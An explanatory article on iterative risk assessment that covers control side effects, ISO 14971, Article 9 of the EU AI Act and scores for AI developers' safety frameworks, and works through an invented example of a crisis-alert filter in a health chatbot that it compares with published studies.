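A wider boundary makes totals harder to compare. The landlord's smoke alarms left 6.9 harms a year. Suppose the landlord halves the falls, which brings the total down to 6.4, but the next assessment also counts 1.6 harms a year to neighbours whom the alarms wake at night, which raises it to 8. The alarms appear to have become more dangerous, although the tenants are safer and the alarms were already waking the neighbours. Reporting one round's total under both the old and new boundaries avoids this confusion.

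### What starts a round early

Many organisations review their controls once a year, but some events call for an earlier review. WorkSafe Victoria, the workplace safety regulator of an Australian state, tells employers in *Monitor, review and revise risk controls* to review controls before any significant change to the workplace, after an injury or near miss, and when they learn something new about a hazard. Reviewing before a change is better than reviewing after it, when people may already be exposed. The regulator also tells employers to consult employees.

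These triggers all require somebody to notice an event, and gradual change, such as the growing workload at Buncefield, may never produce one. *Effective revalidation of risk assessments Delta HAZOP* describes a method for finding "subtle or creeping changes" since the last study of an industrial process. An assessor can do something similar by comparing today's staffing, workload and equipment with those recorded in the previous assessment.

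Test results can also trigger a round if the organisation chooses a threshold in advance. Suppose a company runs 100 trials of its filter every quarter and *q* is 1 per cent. A threshold of two or more failures would cause a false alarm in about 26 per cent of quarters, and people might soon stop taking it seriously. A threshold of four would cause one in only about 2 per cent of quarters. If *q* rose to 5 per cent, the threshold of four would still detect the change within one quarter about 74 per cent of the time. As the Challenger waivers showed, somebody other than the control's owner should be able to start the round.

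### When to stop

The organisation can stop adding controls when the remaining risk meets criteria set beforehand and the latest controls add no unacceptable risk of their own. If it can't meet both conditions, it has to abandon the activity or restrict it to a form that meets them.

People who choose the criteria after seeing the results can choose ones that the results satisfy. The check on the latest controls is necessary because nobody has yet examined the last one added for side effects. Stopping also lasts only until the next trigger.

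It is hard to decide to abandon a project midway through, when adding one more control always seems easier than giving up. It helps to decide early what would end the project, such as reaching a set date or a maximum number of rounds.

### Why rounds need not converge

It's tempting to assume that enough rounds will eventually make any activity safe. Suppose an activity causes 16 harms a year. Each round halves the existing harm, but the new controls add one harm a year. The yearly total falls from 16 to 9, then 5.5, then 3.75, and gets ever closer to 2 without reaching it. In general, if each round leaves a share *a* of the harm and adds *b*, the total approaches

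*b*/(1 − *a*)

If the organisation's limit is one harm a year, it will never meet that limit by repeating the same kind of round. It would need controls with fewer side effects, or a different way of carrying out the activity.

Successive risk assessments can also add a control, remove it, and then add it again. When German airlines dropped the rule requiring two people in the cockpit, they returned to roughly the arrangement they had before the Germanwings crash. That may have been right, but unless the airlines recorded why they dropped the rule, another crash of this kind could lead them to adopt it and drop it again.

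Sometimes the activity changes faster than anyone can assess it. If an AI developer takes four months to complete a risk assessment but replaces its model every three, each assessment will describe a model that has already been replaced.

Repeated risk assessments may produce fewer new findings because few hazards remain, or because the remaining ones are of a kind the method doesn't find. Process engineers often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow or pressure were too high. According to *Effective revalidation of risk assessments Delta HAZOP*, repeating the usual techniques reveals less and less at plants that have already had at least two of these studies, which could happen for either reason.

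Two teams working separately can help to tell these apart. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If its 15 hazards are also half of the total, there are 30. Together the teams found 25, so they missed about five. Teams with similar training tend to find the same hazards and miss the same ones, so five is probably too low.

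### The loop in ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, sets out a complete loop. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022), a guide by a specialist at Philips, divides it into six steps: planning, risk assessment, risk control, evaluation of the overall residual risk, a review before release, and the collection of information during production and afterwards. The standard itself, *Medical devices* (ISO, 2019), requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels. The criteria must take account of regulations, other standards and the state of the art, which limits how lenient the criteria can be.

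A hypothetical pump gives hospital patients a strong painkiller. The manufacturer sets its risk criteria, then finds that a sticking valve could cause an overdose. It adds a sensor that stops the pump when the flow is too high. The manufacturer must verify separately that the sensor was built into the pump as planned and that the sensor works. Then it estimates the remaining risk again.

If the risk is still too high, the manufacturer looks for further controls. If none is practicable, it may weigh the pump's benefits against the remaining risk. If the benefits are too small, it can change the design or narrow the intended use, for example by excluding children. If it does neither, it has to abandon the pump.

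Clause 7.5 of the standard deals with risks arising from control measures. As van Vroonhoven explains, the manufacturer has to check that its controls don't introduce new risks or affect other risks. The pump's sensor introduces a new risk, because a false reading could stop the pump and leave a patient in severe pain. The manufacturer might add an alarm that sounds when the pump stops, but this would affect other risks, because another alarm in a ward full of them could slow the nurses' response to other devices. Medtech Insight's *Crosswalk* lists a clause with the same title in the 2007 edition, so manufacturers have had years to get used to this check.

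Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating the risk without a control that is always part of the design, since nobody will sell the device that way. This saves effort, but it could make the net-effect test harder, because that test depends on comparing the risk with and without the control. For a control with a plausible side effect, such as the pump's sensor, even a rough estimate of the harm without it seems worthwhile.

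After judging each risk separately, the manufacturer evaluates them together and compares the overall risk with the device's benefits. Suppose a device has 40 risks, each seriously harming 1 patient in 10,000. Any one of them might be acceptable alone, but together they seriously harm about 1 patient in 250.

The loop continues after release. Manufacturers must actively collect information from users, suppliers and public sources, including information about similar products, and can't simply wait for complaints. According to van Vroonhoven, four kinds of discovery require action:

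- a hazard that nobody had identified
- a risk that is no longer acceptable
- benefits that no longer outweigh the overall risk
- a change in the state of the art

A manufacturer could therefore have to reopen the assessment of an older pump that works as it always has after a competitor releases a safer one. It reviews its file, decides whether the pump needs new controls, and may have to act on pumps already in hospitals. It also considers what the discovery means for its earlier risk management, because if it missed one hazard by never asking night nurses how they use the pump, it has probably missed others.

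Van Vroonhoven's description of what the standard requires is not evidence of how well manufacturers meet it. The official guidance on applying the standard is also due to be replaced. *Medical devices*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists 6 July 2026 as the start of work on the replacement.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require a similar loop for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or credit assessment. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider must run a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, consider further risks that appear in data collected after release, and adopt measures against the risks it identifies. It must also test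 the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard and overall.

Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes Article 9 as a backup. It requires providers of high-risk systems to look for the risks that remain after they have met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. Schuett analysed the 2021 proposal, but this reading also fits the final text.

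Unlike clause 7.5, Article 9 doesn't explicitly require providers to check whether a control has created a new risk, though it does require them to consider how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems interact. A careful provider would check anyway, because a control's side effect can be a foreseeable risk of the system. But the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a hospital cuts its night staff because it trusts an AI monitor, the resulting harm might fall outside Article 9.

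The article also leaves a small gap between what later data reveals and the measures providers must adopt. It requires measures against the risks identified at the start of the process, but covers risks found in later data in a separate step. Since the process is iterative, the sensible reading is that a newly found risk joins the list of identified risks on the next pass, though the article doesn't say this explicitly.

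Those later data come from the monitoring that *Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires. Providers must collect and analyse data on an AI system's performance throughout its life and, where relevant, examine how it interacts with other AI systems. Police forces and other law-enforcement users don't have to share sensitive operational data, so providers may learn less about failures in law enforcement. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

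None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. That was six days before many of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The table takes the original dates from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and the current dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

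| High-risk AI systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Companies that already manage risk under another EU law may combine those procedures with the ones Article 9 requires. A medical device maker could therefore extend its existing risk management process instead of building a second one. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission must publish guidance on this by August 2027.

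### What AI developers' frameworks promise

The Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the riskiest models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to supply a safety framework.

Researchers at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 per cent means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10 per cent that it barely acknowledges it, and 100 per cent that it meets the highest standard. Two more researchers checked all the initial scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18.

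Several of the criteria correspond to parts of the loop described here.

| Part of the loop | Scores of the 12 frameworks |
|---|---|
| Looking for unknown kinds of risk | All 10 per cent or below |
| Using red-teaming results to revise risk models | All 10 per cent or below |
| Monitoring for new risks after release | 9 at 10 per cent or below |
| Tracking outside changes, such as more capable attackers | 10 at 10 per cent or below |
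| Testing models at set intervals | 7 at 10 per cent or below; Naver 90, Anthropic 100 |
| Setting numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | All 10 per cent or below |

Companies can make firm commitments to regular testing. Naver, a South Korean company with one of the highest scores for this, promises to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. But regular tests for familiar dangers, such as help with biological weapons, may not reveal other kinds of danger. Amazon and G42 say that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process for finding them.

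The researchers calculated that a company could score 54 per cent overall by copying its competitors' best practice on every criterion. This would hardly help with unknown risks, because no competitor scores above 10 per cent on them. To manage those risks, companies would have to borrow methods from other industries or develop their own.

The scores measure written promises, and a company's practice may be better or worse. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the researchers gave no credit for work outside the framework, since a company may have stopped doing it. xAI promised to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the model card (a report on a model's testing and risks) that would have done so. The criteria also reflect SaferAI's own views, because one of the researchers helped write the paper they are based on. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework,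 which came third. Even so, slightly harsh grading is unlikely to explain scores this low on every framework.

Frameworks also change. The study's scores for Anthropic are out of date because they cover the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Revisions don't always make a framework stronger. xAI's draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version left them out. The researchers found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

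Companies may also have a legal reason to stay vague. A California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a commitment that says only that the company "may consider" something is hard to violate. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring certain commitments from all companies. For example, they could require that whenever a model does something harmful that no existing risk scenario covers, a named person adds it to the risk model within 30 days and checks whether the company's other models do it too.

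## A worked example: three rounds on a crisis alert in a health chatbot

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company runs a chatbot that answers health questions in 100,000 conversations a month. In 200 of them, the user is in crisis, for example thinking about suicide. The company's counsellors can answer 1,200 cases a month in time to help and already take 300 direct calls from people in crisis. The chatbot can't alert the counsellors, so all 200 users go unhelped.

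The company adds a filter that alerts the counsellors when it finds certain words. The counsellors can't tell a true alert from a false one until they open it, so they answer alerts and calls in random order. When there are more cases than they can handle, they answer the excess late. In this example, anyone answered late counts as unhelped.

### Round one: a short word list

The filter covers 70 per cent of crises, or 140 of the 200. A software fault loses 5 per cent of the alerts for these, so 7 never arrive and 133 do. The filter also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other 99,800 conversations, which is 998 false alarms. The counsellors now have

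300 + 133 + 998 = 1,431 cases

or 231 too many, so 16 per cent of all cases are late. These include about 21 true alerts and 48 direct callers. With the 60 crises the filter can't see and the 7 lost alerts, about 137 people go unhelped (the parts add up to 136 only because of rounding).

Here the formula for yearly harm is applied to a single month, and the 60 unseen crises are the gap in coverage. The lost and late alerts both count towards *q*, because those users would have had no help without the filter either. The rate of failure on demand is therefore about 20 per cent, four times what a test of the software alone would show. The 48 late callers count towards *g*, because the counsellors answered every call in time before the filter existed. The filter still passes the net-effect test, because it gets help to about 112 users and delays 48 callers.

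### Round two: a longer word list

After round one, the 60 unseen crises are the largest remaining problem, so the company adds more words to the list. Coverage rises to 85 per cent, leaving 30 crises unseen, but false alarms double to 2 per cent of ordinary conversations. The counsellors now have about 2,458 cases, and they reach just over half of them late. About 83 true alerts and 154 callers wait too long, and the software loses another 8.5 alerts. In total, about 275 are missed, lost or late, which is worse than having no filter.

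The company tried to reduce the largest term, as the landlord did with the carbon monoxide alarms. This went wrong because the terms were connected. The same counsellors answer true alerts, false alarms and calls, so closing the gap in coverage raised both *q* and *g*.

A short calculation before the change would have revealed the problem. After taking the 300 calls, the counsellors have time for 900 alerts. The longer list produces about 162 true alerts, which leaves time for roughly 740 false alarms, or 0.74 per cent of ordinary conversations. If the false alarm rate exceeds about 1.4 per cent, the longer list does more harm than having no filter.

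The company could also tell counsellors to answer calls before alerts. No call would then be answered late, and the total would fall to about 133. But the same rule would have reduced round one's total to about 94, so the longer list would still be worse than round one's.

### Round three: a second check

The company keeps the longer list and adds an AI model that reads each flagged conversation before the alert goes to a counsellor. This second check cuts false alarms to 0.2 per cent of ordinary conversations, about 200 a month, but also loses 5 per cent of the true alerts, about 8. Demand falls to about 653 cases and nobody is late. The total is 30 + 8.5 + 8, or about 47.

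The longer list is now worth having. With the short list and the same second check, about 74 people would go unhelped.

The second check is a new control, so the assessor has to look for all three kinds of failure in it. It may be unable to recognise some crises. OpenAI says that signs of risk in conversations with its own chatbot can be subtle or spread across messages, so a check that reads only the flagged message would miss some of them. If the check loses 40 per cent of true alerts instead of 5, the total rises to about 103. That is still better than round one, and the check would have to lose about 61 per cent to bring the total back to round one's level.

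The check may also stop working. Suppose it is down a tenth of the time and lets every alert through during outages. The company then gets round two's results a tenth of the time and round three's the rest, for an average of about 69, assuming each outage lasts long enough for a queue to build up. Blocking every alert during an outage seems less cautious but would give a lower average, about 62, because in this example a flooded queue is worse than no filter.

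| Situation | Crises unseen | Alerts lost | Alerts late | Callers late | Total unhelped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Round one | 60 | 7 | 21 | 48 | 137 |
| Round two | 30 | 8.5 | 83 | 154 | 275 |
| Round three | 30 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| Round three, check loses 40 per cent of true alerts | 30 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 103 |
| Round three, check down a tenth of the time | 30 | 16 | 8 | 15 | 69 |

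The most likely side effect of the second check is that the counsellors look underused. With only 653 cases a month, a manager might cut their capacity from 1,200 to 700. Help would still arrive on time on an ordinary day, but during an outage people would go unhelped at a rate of about 369 a month instead of 275.

Capacity can also fall for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The San Francisco Standard's *Crisis hotlines are getting wiped out* (2025) describes a California support line that was losing 80 per cent of its state funding and expected to answer only a fifth of its 30,000 monthly calls. If the counsellors in the example could answer only 240 cases a month, about 333 people would go unhelped in round three, compared with 260 if the company switched the filter off. The control record should therefore list the counsellors' capacity under "depends on", and a cut in staff should trigger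 a new assessment.

### False alarms in real systems

The closest real match to round three is a system at Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online. Its patients write to their clinicians rather than to a chatbot, but the detection works similarly. The system selects messages using a list of 275 words and phrases, then scores them with a statistical model. Swaminathan, López and colleagues tested it on 102,471 messages that patients sent in October 2022 (*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, 2023).

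The word list alone flagged 9 per cent of ordinary messages, compared with 2 per cent in round two. At that rate, the longer list in the example would leave about 441 people without help. After the second stage, only about 0.3 per cent of ordinary messages raised an alarm, close to the 0.2 per cent in round three. The second stage missed 13 of the 529 crises that reached it, or 2.5 per cent, half the rate in the example. Round three therefore looks achievable, but round two probably understates the word list's false alarms.

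The alerts also helped Cerebral's staff find urgent messages among routine ones. Crisis specialists used to take more than nine hours on average to respond to a message. With the system, they typically assessed a flagged message about ten minutes after the patient sent it.

Its coverage is harder to judge. Swaminathan and colleagues report that the word list caught 99 per cent of crises and missed four, including messages with phrases such as "tired of being alive". But their table of message characteristics shows 28 crises among the messages the list excluded, which would put coverage at 95 per cent. Both figures depend on staff having noticed and reported the crises the system missed. At Cerebral, people read the other messages anyway, but a chatbot company may have nobody to do this.

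To decide how sensitive the system should be, Cerebral asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. They settled on 20. A fixed ratio like this can mislead when staff are close to their limit. In the example, a false alarm delays nobody while the counsellors have time to spare. But at round one's level of demand, every four additional false alarms delay one person on average, which does as much harm as one missed crisis.

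Test results can be a poor guide to the false alarm rate in live use. On an earlier test set, Cerebral's statistical model wrongly flagged 88 per cent of the messages that weren't crises. In live use, it flagged 3 per cent of the non-crisis messages that reached it. The test set included many messages that patients sent in the week before a crisis, which are hard to tell from crisis messages.

A test can also make a detector look better than it would be in use. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports that 98 per cent of its detector's crisis alerts were correct. But 104 of the 178 test messages were crises. The detector found 83 per cent of them and wrongly flagged about 2 of the 74 others. At the same detection and false-alarm rates in the example, where only 1 conversation in 500 is a crisis, it would raise about 2,700 false alarms a month and about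 6 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

### Coverage and lost alerts in real chatbots

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. The chatbot has a separate two-stage classifier that checks for signs of suicide risk or self-injury and displays a banner with sources of help when it finds them. An AI model reviewed the conversations afterwards, and clinicians checked those that the model had flagged but the classifier had not.

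The classifier had caught 456 of the flagged conversations and missed 80 that clinicians confirmed as real. If all 456 were real too, it caught about 85 per cent of the known cases, the same coverage as the longer word list. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk, and the classifier missed the user's later references to it.

Ash's conversational model interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. It did the same in 77 of the 80 cases the classifier missed, so it works as a second layer of protection. Because the researchers tested the model on cases that had already got past the classifier, this is good evidence that the two don't usually fail together. It is weaker evidence about cases that the reviewing model also missed. To look for those, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. They found six with signs of risk, and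 Ash had offered resources in all six. But with only six cases, Ash's true miss rate could be as high as 46 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

The audit of Ash also ran into the problem from round two. At first, clinicians checked a conversation if the reviewing model flagged it in at least one of four runs. This produced too many false alarms to keep up with, so for the second batch they required three of four. The stricter rule probably missed few real failures, because in the first batch, none of the 318 conversations flagged only once or twice involved a user at risk who went without crisis resources.

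The example assumes that the software loses 5 per cent of alerts, which may be optimistic. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's health chatbot 14 written cases of patients with suicidal thoughts. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in only four. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 versions that described only symptoms and in none of the 16 that also included normal test results. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

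The patients were invented, and the prompts required the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency, so real conversations might go differently. Even without the banner, the chatbot told the patient with normal test results to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But an assessor should still vary the details around a crisis when testing an alert, because someone who tested only descriptions of this patient's symptoms would have concluded that the banner never failed.

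Some gaps are known from the start. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature that can alert a person the user has chosen. It works only if the user has set it up beforehand, and NPR (2026) reported that it wasn't available in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can estimate the coverage. If one user in ten had set it up, and ChatGPT recognised 85 per cent of crises, the feature would cover 8.5 per cent of them. ChatGPT can still encourage users who haven't set it up to call a crisis line.

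### What the model leaves out

The example counts every unhelped person as one equal harm, although a late answer is usually better than none. If a late answer did half as much harm as no answer, round two's total would fall to about 157, and the longer list would be better than no filter but still worse than round one, at about 102. The people who wait may also differ in how urgently they need help, which the model can't represent.

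What counts as "in time" is also a choice. OpenAI has a trained person review each Trusted Contact alert before sending it, and aims to finish the review in under an hour. That could be quick enough for someone whose distress has been building for weeks but too slow for someone in immediate danger.

Answering an alert also doesn't guarantee that anybody gets help. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested Sona, a chatbot with clinicians on call. In the second phase, the clinicians began trying to contact people an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert, but reached only 73 of the 172 people (42 per cent). If the counsellors in round three reached the same share, another 88 people would go without a conversation, raising the total from 47 to about 135. The comparison is rough, because most of Sona's alerts came from a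 questionnaire rather than chats, and people the clinicians couldn't reach still received information about crisis services.

Once users know about the filter, some might avoid words that trigger a call from a stranger. If this reduced the longer list's coverage to 70 per cent, round three's total would rise to about 74. Others might learn from the chatbot that counsellors are available and call them directly, which would get them help but also add to the 300 calls. The company could watch for both by tracking the number of calls and having clinicians read a random sample of conversations that triggered no alert.

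The model also spreads demand evenly over the month, which is unrealistic. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, analysed a year of chats at Supportiv, a service where people talk in small groups with a human moderator. In July, the number of users with suicidal thoughts but no active intent was 45 per cent above the monthly average.

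Demand can also vary within a day. Suppose the counsellors in round three work three equal shifts, each able to answer 400 cases a month, and two thirds of the cases arrive during the evening shift. The evening staff then have about 435 cases, 35 more than they can answer, even though the team has plenty of time to spare overall. About 25 more people with real crises wait too long, and the total rises from 47 to about 71. Moving some counsellors to the evening would remove this delay without changing the filter.
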